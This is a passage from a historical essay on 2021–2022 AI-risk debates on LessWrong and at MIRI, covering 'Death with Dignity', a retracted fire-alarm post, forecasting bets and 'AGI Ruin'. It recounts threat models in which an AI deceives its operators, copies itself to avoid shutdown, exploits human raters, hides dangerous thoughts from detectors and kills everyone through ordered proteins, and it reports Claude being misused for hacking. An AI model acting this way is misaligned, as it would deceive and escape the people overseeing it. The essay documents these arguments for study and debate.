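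Yudkowsky had advised against some of this in the chat itself, doubting that money or public fear would help. Understandably, a reader who accepted his outlook might still look for drastic measures, and he had offered few. Demaree thought people first needed evidence that smart outsiders could check, because false alarms would do a lot of harm. Demaree noted that Yudkowsky called his timeline short, but he couldn't find specific figures. He instead wrote that Soares gave "a very substantial chance" to AGI in 2 to 20 years, which is more than Soares had said. Demaree has since withdrawn his endorsement of the post.

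Readers could now discuss the outlook openly, but some had become cautious about discussing remedies. One commenter held back ideas for controlling the world's supply of computing power, unsure whether MIRI or LessWrong wanted public speculation about such divisive measures, and thought people would understandably prefer to discuss them in private.

### The rest of the series

The chat was one of two posts that led up to a much larger release. Bensinger edited the logs of further discussions, posted them in chronological order, and collected them in *2021 MIRI Conversations*. The EA Forum version, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, lists participants from MIRI, FHI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, including Cotra. Karnofsky also took part. The early logs are about how hard alignment is and how suddenly AI might improve as it approaches human level.

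The participants spoke under their own names. According to the introduction to one of the first logs, MIRI published complete records of the channels it had set up, and removed nothing of substance except the names of people who did not want to be cited. Someone who thanked MIRI for the first instalment asked why such a discussion had not happened sooner. MIRI replied that it wasn't sure why it had never tried publishing chat logs before. If that reply was accurate, some of the earlier silence may have come from the work of turning conversations into essays, and had little to do with fears about what readers would do with them.

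MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced the last four logs and linked to Alexander's article about the dispute over biological anchors. On 2 March, Yudkowsky, Soares, Christiano, Shah and Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, took questions on LessWrong in MIRI's *AI views and disagreements AMA*. Anyone could post questions and objections, whether or not they had read the series, whereas six months earlier Yudkowsky had asked his questioners not to share the link.

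## Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity", April 2022

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong. He wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard. Since survival was out of reach, he argued, people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment but at least knew it. He gave Christiano's proposals no chance of working in time, and he expected little more from Chris Olah's research on the inside of neural networks. At best, Olah's methods might let somebody at DeepMind warn that a system could be planning to deceive its operators. The managers would ask what to do, and nobody would know how to build a system that did not plan to deceive them. The managers would then carry on, because the warning was uncertain and competitors were close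 behind. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, he predicted, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

Yudkowsky still thought it better for someone to give that warning than for nobody to try. As in the September chat, he wanted people to be ready to use a miracle if one came. He therefore denied that dignity meant accepting death or giving up the fight.

### Dignity as a number

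Yudkowsky measured dignity by the log odds of humanity's survival. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If p is the probability of survival, then:

log odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

With logarithms to base 2, every doubling of the odds adds one bit.

| Change in the chance of survival | Change in the odds | Gain in log odds | Gain in probability |
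|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 1:9,999 to 1:4,999 | 1 bit | 0.01 points |
| 1% to 2% | 1:99 to 1:49 | 1 bit | 1 point |
| 50% to 51% | 1:1 to 1.04:1 | 0.06 bits | 1 point |
| 50% to 67% | 1:1 to 2:1 | 1 bit | 17 points |

Going from 1% to 2% therefore earns as much dignity as going from 50% to 67%. Yudkowsky joked that a project could earn one bit of dignity by doubling humanity's chances "from 0% to 0%", meaning that both numbers round to zero. He wanted to give people a goal they could reach. Someone who thinks survival has one chance in ten thousand can't expect to change that probability noticeably, but might still double the odds.

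The log-odds measure also lets people agree on the value of a piece of work even if they disagree about how likely humanity is to survive. One commenter imagined survivors of a plane crash at sea who know that the shore lies to the west, but not how far. The optimist expects to swim a few miles and the pessimist a thousand, yet they can agree on how far they have come. Another commenter supposed that a great discovery cut an optimist's estimate of doom from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. The optimist's estimated chance of survival rises by 10 percentage points and Yudkowsky's by 1, but in log odds the gains are similar, at about 1.2 bits and 1 bit.

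A third commenter used a lottery to show a flaw in choosing between plans by this measure. Suppose a coin toss gives humanity either a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival. The average is 0.55%, which is better than a certain 0.5%. But the average of the two log odds corresponds to a chance of only about 0.32%, so somebody maximising expected log odds would choose the certain 0.5% over the lottery. They might also avoid learning how bad things were. A defender replied that log odds are a guide for the short run, and that only the probability counts in the long run. The defender argued that a gambler who expects many more bets stakes only a fraction of their money each time, and that people who expect many more chances to make small improvements should be similarly cautious until survival becomes reasonably likely.

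### The case against desperate measures

The post consists largely of questions from imaginary readers. In much of it, Yudkowsky tries to keep people who expect everyone to die from concluding that they have nothing left to lose.

One of these readers has a clever scheme and ignores the objections to it, reasoning that if they are right, everyone will die anyway. Yudkowsky answered that people rarely reason this way only once, and that when they meet another unpleasant fact they assume it away too. If someone makes three independent assumptions, each with a one in ten chance of being true, they are planning for a world that has a one in a thousand chance of being real. He also thought that most plans fail in an untested field full of unforeseen dangers. A plan that looked 40% likely to work would in practice have no chance, and even one that looked certain to him might have only a 50% chance.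 Pursuing the scheme would also use up resources that more realistic people would need if a good surprise came along.

Another imaginary reader suggests lying about how much hope there is, to keep everybody calm and the money coming in. Yudkowsky replies that his ethics "aren't for sale at the price point of failure", and that if good people lied, nobody could rely on their words and they could not coordinate when an opportunity appeared. He compares lying to robbing a bank to help the poor. Some people considering the robbery think at once about insurance costs, the chance of getting caught and the loss of trust. Anyone who counts only the money as a consequence, he writes, should stop using expected utility and rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong.

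Yudkowsky's case against desperate acts depends on his claim that they nearly always make things worse. Under the log-odds measure alone, a crime that doubled a 0.01% chance of survival would earn a full bit of dignity, which could make such acts look more attractive. One commenter thought people should break ethical rules if doing so added even one in 100,000 to the odds of success. Another answered that most people who estimate such tiny effects get the sign wrong. Yudkowsky asked whether the plan was really to do the bad thing and then almost certainly have everybody die anyway, even if it worked.

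In that last reply, Yudkowsky relied on ordinary probability, because he judged the gain too small to justify the act. He reasoned similarly about his own effort. He had fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when survival seemed about 50% likely, and was now taking some time off. A small gain in log odds raises the probability of survival about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1%, because the gain in probability is proportional to p(1 − p). In effect, he used log odds to decide what was worth being proud of and probability to decide how much to sacrifice for it. These uses are compatible, but a reader could easily adopt the log-odds standard without also using probability to limit the sacrifice.

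### What he left out about dates

Yudkowsky gave no date for AGI in the post. He came closest near the end, where he told readers who wanted comfort that many serious people would say AGI was thirty years away.

One commenter could not tell whether Yudkowsky despaired because he expected AGI within ten years or because he thought alignment was so difficult that even 5,000 people working on it for 15 years would be unlikely to make real progress. The commenter asked him for separate probabilities, and thought the difference mattered a great deal for policy. If AGI was 15 or 20 years away, the United States and China might have time to agree on controlling the chips needed to train it.

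Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, said he didn't know the answer. He guessed that Yudkowsky was more confident that alignment was hard than that he could predict when AGI would arrive, and quoted the December dialogue in which Yudkowsky had declined to name years. Bensinger's reading of the post is probably right, since almost everything in it would apply equally if AGI were forty years off. Within about a week, the commenter had settled on a timeline of 5 to 15 years and wanted to raise an alarm.

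The prediction was also hard to test because it had no date. A sceptic asked whether Yudkowsky would admit a mistake if no serious danger had appeared in two years. Someone offered to concede if they were both still alive and free in twenty years.

### Speaking plainly on April Fool's Day

Yudkowsky explained why he was speaking openly by having an imaginary reader ask whether this was unwise when fools might be driven to desperation. He answered that he had tried for a while to avoid panicking people, that this hadn't worked any better than the other things he had tried, and that no plans were left for a panic to disrupt. He also thought that if humanity did survive, it would be partly because people had talked about the danger. MIRI had given a similar explanation for publishing its conversations, but Yudkowsky was more explicit about what he had feared.

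Some commenters thought that careful disclosure had failed too. When one proposed a louder strategy that would begin with Elon Musk, another replied that the community had already helped persuade Musk of the danger in 2014. He gave $10 million to FLI and then helped create OpenAI, which many people in the field considered one of the most damaging things anyone had done. A third recalled that people had avoided telling politicians that AI was powerful and dangerous, in case the politicians heard only that it was powerful. They told "smart nerds" instead, who mostly missed the warning too. If that is right, choosing the audience had not removed the hazard of drawing attention to AI.

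Yudkowsky argued for plain speech in the post but ended it with a denial. The last imaginary reader asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky answers, and then calls it a preview of what he might need to say later if things became that desperate. When the reader asks which version to believe, Yudkowsky says they must work out what is true. He wanted to give people who might otherwise react badly "an easy line of retreat".

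Bensinger later wrote a clarification, endorsed by Yudkowsky and Soares, which said that only the title and the answer about April Fool's Day were jokes. The rest was sincere, though "0%" was loosely worded. MIRI had not given up, and it did not require its researchers to share Yudkowsky's outlook or use his slogan. In a survey the year before, five MIRI researchers had put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, so only two thought the chance of success was below 5%. MIRI later changed its strategy, and in 2024 it expected to prioritize policy and communications over research.

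Anyone who had not seen the clarification could still discount the post. *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* is a speech for the Secular Solstice, a winter gathering popular with rationalists. The speaker quotes the passage about dignity but tells listeners to be very skeptical of it because of its date.

Several readers disliked the ambiguity. One said they would count the denial as a lie if Yudkowsky really thought the situation was this desperate. Another thought it was more like letting a friend believe you enjoyed their cooking, because he was helping people who preferred not to know. A third objected to calling the post candid when it had taken them so long to work out whether he meant it. The angriest commenter said it seemed mean-spirited to blur sarcasm and sincerity in such a bleak message when many readers treated him as an authority. This commenter had heard from three people who spent most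 of a day or longer trying to stop thinking about the post.

### Tears, drinking and new recruits

One reader wrote that the post had brought them to tears and asked how to cope with the idea that humanity was doomed. Another said they were going drinking. A computer science student at MIT, who was choosing a career with two friends, said the post had convinced two of the three not to work on AI or alignment. Someone replied that the students should not treat Yudkowsky's view as the field's, because many people in the field, including a plurality of those with real experience of AI, thought he was wildly overconfident.

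Other readers had the opposite reaction. One felt calmer. Another said that the post and a technical report on an unsolved alignment problem had shown them that nobody knew what to do, and had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment. A third decided they could no longer leave alignment to the experts. A commenter who had talked to newcomers said they would not be surprised if most people who entered the field in the following year did so mainly because of the post. Many had assumed until then that MIRI had the problem under control.

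That estimate is a guess based on occasional conversations, which would have missed people the post drove away. It seems clear that the post recruited some people and discouraged others, but nobody counted either group.

One reader wrote that they felt they were going crazy when they saw how many people had upvoted the post. The reader did not want this kind of content on LessWrong, did not think it would make anyone happier or more productive, and asked the upvoters to explain why they had voted for it. Some had done so because they thought the post was true, others because they valued its advice against wishful thinking or simply wanted people to say what they believed. One upvoter put the chance of success at about 30%, and another had wanted to give Yudkowsky a hug. The score was therefore a poor measure of how many readers shared his outlook.

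### "Play to your outs"

In a prominent comment, one reader rejected this attitude. The commenter said that, whatever the odds, helping humanity die with dignity felt like giving up, and that they would not fight nearly as hard for it. Bensinger liked both the comment and the post. He thought Yudkowsky was trying to keep people in touch with reality and the commenter was trying to keep them motivated, and he advised people to use whichever attitude worked for them.

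Jeffrey Ladish, who posted as landfish, proposed a replacement for Yudkowsky's slogan in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). In the card game Magic: The Gathering, an "out" is a draw that would let a losing player win. A player who is far behind should work out which draws could still save them and play as though one will come, because trying to limit the damage nearly always ends in defeat. Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's under a more motivating name. When he searched for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. He wanted people to keep hoping while admitting that they would probably lose. He also said a leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant pessimism had hurt their motivation.

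Readers objected that a Magic player knows which cards are in the deck, while nobody knows all the ways in which humanity might survive. They worried that someone who saw only one way out could use it to justify a reckless plan and ruin better chances they hadn't noticed. One critic added that a plan that does enormous damage is much easier to devise than one that solves the problem, so the slogan could do harm even if it misled very few people. Ladish agreed that the worry was legitimate. He had warned readers against betting on unlikely schemes and advised anyone without a real out to look for one, but he thought too few people were trying to make good plans at all.

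Another commenter defended "dignity" on practical grounds. If every plan seems to leave no chance of survival, you can't rank the plans by that chance, but you may still be able to tell which is more dignified. The critics were probably right that Ladish's slogan gave less protection against the errors Yudkowsky was worried about. But a slogan that makes people stop working also lowers the odds of survival. Ladish wrote in his post that his slogan would suit a wider variety of people, though he said in a comment that he was not very confident it was a good replacement in general.

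### Why April and not November

Yudkowsky had used nearly the same phrase in the transcript MIRI published in November. A commenter on the EA Forum later assumed that Yudkowsky had not expected the April post to have such a large effect, because he had already said much the same thing somewhere widely read.

The transcript was a long discussion among people who knew the field, and the remark about dignity was part of an answer about how to allocate researchers. In April the phrase was in the title of a post, presented as an announcement by MIRI. Yudkowsky told ordinary readers how to feel and behave, and they could argue about that, and about the joke, without understanding any technical work. By then MIRI had also published months of further conversations, which one reader described as so long and complicated that Alexander had written a summary of just one of them.

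The title probably mattered most, since Ladish and others who accepted much of the post's advice still objected to how the title was worded. The post also reached people who had never followed the earlier debate. A later visitor who searched for AI risk on LessWrong said it was the first post they found, and feared that most people who followed a link to it would read only the title or opening summary.

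## The retracted call for a fire alarm and the bets against it, April 2022

In the week after Yudkowsky's post about dignity, Google and OpenAI announced four results that alarmed many LessWrong readers:

- PaLM was a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. It could explain jokes and solve arithmetic word problems step by step, and on some tasks it did far better than the scores of smaller models had suggested it would.
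- DALL-E 2, from OpenAI, turned a written description into a realistic picture. It produced sharper images than its predecessor and could also edit existing ones.
- SayCan, from Google, let a language model direct a robot in a kitchen. The language model rated how useful each possible step would be, other software estimated how likely the robot was to manage it, and the robot took the step with the best combined score.
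- Socratic Models, also from Google, made existing models for language, images and sound work together without further training. The models passed information to each other in ordinary sentences.

By 8 April, an anonymous LessWrong user called Not Relevant had responded with *[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). ("Retracted" was added to the title later.) Not Relevant saw more than a 30% chance that AI was three to seven years from "extremely dangerous levels of capability", which meant between April 2025 and April 2029. Yudkowsky's outlook, published a week earlier, had given no date.

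The first version went further, calling it "quite likely" that a fast takeoff had begun and that AGI was two to five years away. The author soon changed the estimate and admitted misusing the term "fast takeoff", which usually refers to an AI system rapidly improving itself.

### What the leaders were supposed to do

The author argued that nobody knew how to build an AI system that pursues goals and also lets people turn it off. A system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it stays on, so a capable one with internet access would copy itself to as many places as it could. Engineers usually get complex machines right by trial and error, which is impossible with a machine they can't stop. The author offered $1,000 to anyone who raised an objection that nobody had yet refuted.

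The author thought most AI researchers had never considered this problem because they did not believe in AGI. The author therefore argued that the leaders of effective altruism should switch to open advocacy among AI experts and try to reach nearly every major laboratory in the United States, Britain and China. The first aim would be to restrict the use of computing power. The author asked whether Karnofsky would pull the alarm, and a commenter pointed out that Karnofsky had a conflict of interest because his wife was the president of Anthropic.

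The title recalled Yudkowsky's 2017 essay, which had predicted that no event would ever serve as a fire alarm for AGI. The proposal in effect offered a way around that problem, since trusted people could agree to raise the alarm themselves. When a commenter complained that the post did not justify its strongest claim, the author replied that it was meant to help coordinate people who had independently reached the same conclusion.

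### "A bit of an infohazard"

One reader asked what to read to understand why the new papers mattered so much. The author claimed to have no time to write an explanation. The reader answered that if AGI was so close, the whole movement would have to change its strategy, and everyone would need to know the evidence.

The author conceded the point but called the explanation "a bit of an infohazard" and gave only a hint. The hint concerned EfficientZero, a program that had learned to play Atari games from about two hours of experience by planning ahead in a compressed internal description of the game. The author told readers to imagine a version that used language as its internal description, and to ask which of the necessary parts nobody had shown to work in the past week. The author would not say which papers might overcome EfficientZero's limitations, to avoid giving irresponsible readers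 a research plan.

Vaniver had described this case in 2019, in which someone expects AGI soon because two technologies may fit together. The author revealed the combination but withheld the details. Anyone who could act on the hint could probably have thought of the idea without it, so the hint is unlikely to have done much harm. But a sceptic needed the missing details to check the 30%.

The author was also less committed to openness than the title suggests. In another comment they wrote that it was "undoubtedly the better choice" to have no public opinion about timelines while privately acting on what one knows.

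### Objections to the alarm

Someone who spent time around EA's leaders wrote that the week's progress had upset them too, but that the post contained no plan. They feared that the community would "spend our chips", achieve nothing real and perhaps lose its ability to think carefully. They offered to argue for a strategy if somebody could convince them it would work.

The author had claimed that a false alarm would not hurt credibility, because AI's effects on society would be obvious within three years. A critic replied that many things affect society without posing a 30% chance of catastrophe. The author had named no event that would show the forecast was wrong, and so could claim to have been basically right whatever happened. If nothing terrible happened soon, the movement might have wasted money and damaged its reputation.

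Another commenter feared that a successful alarm would make governments rush to look as though they were doing everything possible. The result would be badly aimed bans and a transfer of power from researchers to agencies that effective altruists could not influence. The author accepted that this was a real risk.

A fourth objection was the old worry about attention hazards. People might accept that AI could transform civilisation within ten years without accepting that alignment was extremely hard, and one commenter expected Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg to call for faster development. The author answered that the sharpest people in AI already knew AGI might be near, and that everyone else would know within a few years. Another reader doubted this, since Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had been available since 2014 and many experts still could not take the idea seriously. If that reader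 was right, an alarm could still attract people who had not yet realised what they might gain from AGI.

Commenters also doubted that governments would restrict computing power. The author thought no country had a reason to build an AGI that would kill its own people. But countries would be competing for the powerful systems that come just before AGI, and nobody could say where the line lay. One commenter noted that nine countries had nuclear weapons, at least four of them despite efforts to stop their spread. The author replied that eight of the nine had never used them. The comparison favours the commenter, because a country can own a bomb for decades without using it, but the danger from an AGI begins when somebody runs it.

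Others disputed the forecast. One critic put the chance of AGI within ten years at no more than 10%, citing Karnofsky's later dates and a survey in which machine-learning researchers gave even odds of AGI by about 2060. Someone replied that the survey was older than the first GPT model and that a new one would surely produce an earlier date. The median in a new survey that summer was 2059, so the field's overall forecast had barely changed.

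At one point the post had 117 points from 124 votes. A typical LessWrong post got about two points per vote, so readers were sharply divided.

### The author keeps the number

On 10 April the author retracted the post, calling it "rash and ill-conceived", but left the text up as a record. They no longer wanted to pull the alarm, because they thought it unlikely to produce the careful, concerted effort needed for success. They called rapid self-improvement the main reason for an alarm, and doubted that AGI built in this way would do it. But they stood by their estimate of how likely roughly human-level AI was.

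The author withdrew the call to act but kept the predicted date. Most objections had been to the call, and several objectors were themselves worried about how fast AI was moving.

The argument spread beyond LessWrong despite the retraction. *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reprinted much of it and joked that LessWrong was one of the few places where people could shame you for not being Bayesian enough. The blogger was more interested in the general question. Strong measures against a pandemic work best early, when it is hardest to convince people that they need them, and the blogger asked what signals would show people that they should act on AI.

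### The bet

The day before the retraction, Barnett and Besiroglu (2022), in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 against the post's view. They worried that the post would push EA's leaders to act hastily. They bet that at most one of seven listed achievements would happen by the deadline. Readers could choose a deadline of 1 January 2026 at even odds, or 1 January 2030 at three to one in the sceptics' favour.

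| Achievement | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | GPT-4 averaged 86.4% in 2023, but Barnett doubted that it had passed every subject |
| One training run using over 10³⁰ FLOPs, or hardware costing $1 billion at cloud prices | Unclear, since companies rarely publish what a run costs |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | A specialised version of Google's Gemini did this in May 2024 |
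| Over 80% on the hardest programming problems in APPS, at the first attempt | Done, according to a commenter in 2025 |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025 |
| A robot that reliably loads and unloads a dishwasher at nearly human speed | Not done by 2025, according to the same commenter |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Not done by 2025, according to the same commenter |

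Two people took the bet. Tomás B. put up $500 against the sceptics' $500 for 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger put up $1,500 against their $500 for 2030. The retracted post's author also offered to take the 2026 bet, but Barnett and Besiroglu listed only the other two.

Barnett conceded a great deal to the other side, since he expected to lose the 2030 bet. He took it because he was staking $500 to win $1,500, which is profitable on average with more than a 25% chance of winning, and he thought his chance was higher than that. To expect a profit, Helm-Burger needed to be more than 75% sure that at least two of the achievements would happen.

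A commenter objected that the bet did not contradict the post, since someone could put the chance of extremely dangerous AI at 30% and still not be 75% sure of two benchmark results. Barnett replied that the seven tasks would be trivial for an AGI and very easy for a system a few steps short of it, so anyone who gave AGI a 30% chance should give these tasks a much higher one. The post's author answered that an AI could become dangerous by being extremely good at writing software and still drive badly. Barnett was right that success on the tasks should be more likely than AGI, but not that it had to be two and a half times as likely.

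The bet also made little financial sense for someone who expected a catastrophe, since they would have little use for winnings that arrived during one. One critic calculated that Helm-Burger's side would lock up its stake for eight years to earn 33%, less than an ordinary index fund would pay. Commenters suggested copying the bet between Yudkowsky and Caplan, in which the person who doubts the catastrophe pays first and gets the money back with a profit if the world survives. Helm-Burger said he didn't mind the terms, because he mainly wanted to show that he took his beliefs seriously.

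LessWrong's moderators put the bet on the front page but left the call for an alarm on the author's personal blog. One explained that the site was mainly for understanding things, and that he did not want to attract users who came to organise others. Another moderator asked where such coordination should happen if not there.

The sceptics soon regretted their list. In June 2022 Google announced Minerva, a language model that solved about half of the MATH problems. The best earlier score had been 6.9%. Barnett downloaded the problems, found that many were routine, and realised that the earlier record belonged to a version of GPT-2, which was already an old model. He cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. In a later retrospective he found fault with nearly every item, though he still thought he had been right about the dishwasher. For example, the computation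 used in the largest training runs was doubling every six months, and another three and a half years at that rate would multiply it by 128, enough to meet the second condition.

Barnett conceded both bets in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, before any two conditions had clearly been met. They would have lost anyway by July 2025 because of the MATH score and the Olympiad results, unless the Gemini model had been trained on the MATH problems, which the rules forbade. In 2024, a commenter cited evidence that some models had been, but another thought the evidence was weak.

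### Metaculus catches up

One commenter on the fire-alarm post saw no meaningful change, despite the recent announcements, on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts into a median. Another checked and found that the median date for AGI had moved from 2043 to 2039 in a week. The site also showed a 25% chance of AGI before April 2029, the end of the author's window. This was surprisingly close to the forecast that had caused the uproar, though the two forecasts concerned different kinds of AI.

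By 12 April the fall had prompted an EA Forum thread called *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022). A week later, New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) relayed Scott Alexander's report that the date for "weakly general AI" had moved to 2033, then added that it was now 2029. It was the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history. According to New Savanna, Alexander credited PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model whose success showed that developers had been training on too little text.

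Even the forecasters had not expected such a large change. In Metaculus' *As of July 1 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first artificial general intelligence* (2020), people predicted what date the site's best forecasters would give that summer. When the question closed on 26 April, the median guess was May 2035. The date the best forecasters gave was June 2030.

Opinion about AGI had changed less than these numbers suggest. "Weakly general AI" meant a single system that could pass a kind of Turing test, do well on a university entrance exam and play a video game, among other things. One commenter in the EA Forum thread warned that AI could already almost do each of these tasks, and that a system which did all of them still could not automate all human work. A Metaculus forecaster had mainly doubted that anyone would bother to combine language and game-playing in one system. In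 May DeepMind announced Gato, which did both, and he moved his date from 2034 to 2026.

Another commenter in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* pointed out that the median had been 2032 in August 2020 and had drifted to 2047 by October 2021. Much of the fall in April 2022 only returned it to where it had been soon after GPT-3.

The April papers may not have started the fall in the forecast date either. A commenter in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a later LessWrong discussion, placed the chart's turning point around December 2021 but could not think of anything important that had happened then. Someone else extrapolated the trend since 2022, in which the forecast date moved 16 years closer every year, and got AGI on October 31, 2023.

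### The claim in 2026

The window opened in April 2025 and has two and a half years left, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. The author never defined "extremely dangerous". If it means that an AI system could do very serious damage, one can reasonably argue that AI reached that point in 2025.

The strongest evidence concerns hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Claude had done most of the work, and people had stepped in only for a few important decisions. The campaign showed that AI could carry out much of a real attack, but it didn't show that AI could cause a catastrophe, because the hackers broke into only a few of their targets.

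The evidence is weaker for biological and chemical weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards against helping people make such weapons. It called this a precaution because it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them.

But the author's argument was about a system that nobody could turn off, and no such system has appeared. People chose the targets in the hacking campaign, and Anthropic banned their accounts as it identified them.

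On the looser meaning, the author was arguably right about the timing. One success is evidence for 30% over lower probabilities, though it can't show that 30% was correct. A commenter at the time gave the same claim a probability of about 10%, so if the claim has come true, the evidence favours the author's number over the commenter's by about three to one.

Barnett's concessions are weaker evidence on this than they seem. He said in 2023 that over two years he had moved his date for AI that scores very highly on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and his date for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047. But he also wrote in *Updating my AI timelines* that AI could be competent, general and dangerous well before it could make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. On that view, dangerous systems could arrive within the author's window even if the transformation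 comes much later.

In 2025 a LessWrong commenter declared that the post had been right and the pushback wrong, citing the lost bets and the release of ChatGPT, which the commenter dated to a month after the retraction. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, more than seven months after the retraction. The longer gap slightly helps the commenter's case, since a campaign begun in April would have had seven months to reach AI experts before the public took notice. But most of the pushback had been about the plan, which the bets did not test. Someone replied that the post's author had been right to change their forecast but had not named a concrete action. The author had named one, restrictions on computing power, but had not explained how EA's leaders could persuade anybody to adopt them.

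## Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", June 2022, and the replies

Yudkowsky spent most of his April post on how people should behave if humanity was not going to survive, and much less on why it wouldn't. He set out his reasons two months later in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), which appeared on LessWrong on 5 June and was also posted on the EA Forum. He wrote its 43 numbered points to contradict the various reasons people had for thinking they could survive AGI.

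In the first nine points, Yudkowsky argued that somebody has to solve alignment and that solving an easier version of the problem would not be enough. In the next 27, he argued that existing methods would fail. The last seven are about the field of AI safety, which he thought was making no real progress.

Yudkowsky's standard for success was low. He would accept an AGI that carried out one enormous engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought alignment was possible, and that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

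Yudkowsky wrote for readers who already knew two ideas. "Orthogonality" means that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. "Instrumental convergence" means that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gain power and avoid being shut down. He told everyone else to find a different introduction. Because his list concentrated on open technical problems, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) gave ten simpler points.

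### The first critical try

Yudkowsky began with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. He saw no reason for AGI to stop at the human level either. In his usual example of what might follow, a system with internet access emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order. It persuades someone to mix the proteins, which form a tiny factory. The factory builds microscopic machines that spread through the air and kill everyone at the same moment.

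Yudkowsky argued that alignment has to work on the "first critical try". Engineers can learn from their failures with weak AI systems, but if a system that can kill everyone is misaligned, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. He thought most of the danger came from this. He expected that people with unlimited retries would find out what works within a hundred years.

He then considered whether people could avoid that test by deciding not to build AGI or by building only weak systems. He thought neither would help for long, because within a few years less careful groups would be able to build a dangerous AGI. The first group to build AGI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", something big enough to stop all the others. His example was destroying every GPU, the kind of chip used to train AI. He argued that no AI weak enough to be safe could do anything on that scale.

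The developers would therefore need to align a system that was able to kill them. They couldn't train it by letting it kill people and then marking its behaviour as wrong, so they would have to train it on safe tasks and hope that its good behaviour carried over to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky gave several reasons to doubt that it would:

- Some problems may not appear until a system is very intelligent. One is that it might behave well in order to deceive its makers. If deception comes about halfway through the order in which such problems appear, then about half of them will first appear in systems that may already be deceiving people.
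- Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people invented contraception. Human abilities carried over to the modern world, while the "goal" of evolution did not. Yudkowsky expected AI training to go the same way, because reality corrects a system's false beliefs but does not correct a goal that happens to fit all its training tasks.
- The people who rate an AI's answers make predictable mistakes. A system that learns to get the highest possible ratings will learn to exploit those mistakes.

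As in April, Yudkowsky thought that looking inside the system would not solve the problem. He added that if researchers trained the system against a detector for dangerous thoughts, they would partly be training the system to have dangerous thoughts that were harder to detect.

In the last part of the list, Yudkowsky wrote that worlds which survive have a written plan by this stage, and that it isn't secret. He said humanity had no plan in which he couldn't quickly find large holes. He again dismissed extra funding, including the idea of paying geniuses from other fields $5 million each, which was similar to one on the EA Forum in November.

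The argument depends heavily on the claim that safe systems are too weak to make a difference. If such systems could help people negotiate limits on computing power, or do useful alignment research, humanity might postpone the first critical try and prepare for it better. Both replies below focused on this claim.

### A deadline without a starting date

*AGI Ruin* gives no year for AGI and no probabilities for particular years. Yudkowsky did mention durations, but he measured them from an event he did not date. He wrote that two years after the leading group is able to destroy the world, five other groups will be able to as well. In several of his examples, Facebook's AI laboratory destroys the world six months after a more careful group has held back. He had described a similar gap in the September chat.

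He also thought AI would probably improve in sudden jumps, each of which might break many safeguards at once. This is a claim about how fast events will move once AI is close to dangerous, so someone could accept it whether they expect AGI in 2027 or 2060.

Timing does matter to one part of the argument, Yudkowsky's claim that humanity was not on course to solve these problems in time. But he judged the field by the quality of its work, not by comparing its rate of progress with a forecast, so readers can't infer a date from his pessimism.

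### Why he published it then

Yudkowsky writes in the preface that he had tried several times to write a well-organised account and failed. People disagreed about which points were the obvious ones, and some were loudly upset if he did not begin with theirs. He gave up and published "a poorly organized list of individual rants" because the alternative was to publish nothing.

Yudkowsky did not say why he published "AGI Ruin" in June 2022. Near the end, he complained that nobody else had written such a list in the roughly five years he had been busy with other things. By his account, then, the delay came from lack of time, failed drafts and a hope that somebody else would do the work, and he did not mention information hazards.

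Six days before "AGI Ruin", MIRI released an older document by Yudkowsky, *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). It discusses the standards an AGI project should meet, including how well it keeps its research private. Yudkowsky opened with Luigi Cadorna, an Italian general in the First World War who lost hundreds of thousands of men in frontal attacks on trenches, as an example of how slowly people give up methods that no longer work.

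According to the editor's note on MIRI's copy of *Six Dimensions*, Yudkowsky wrote the document in November 2017, and the editors had edited it lightly and added reminders of its age. The note gives no reason for keeping the document internal or for releasing it. In the LessWrong comments, one reader was pleased to see an organisation publish something it had originally felt it couldn't. When somebody asked about the timing, the staff member who had published it said that some of MIRI's staff had wanted to release it for years but had never managed a revision they were happy with. The staff member had therefore suggested publishing the old draft almost as it was.

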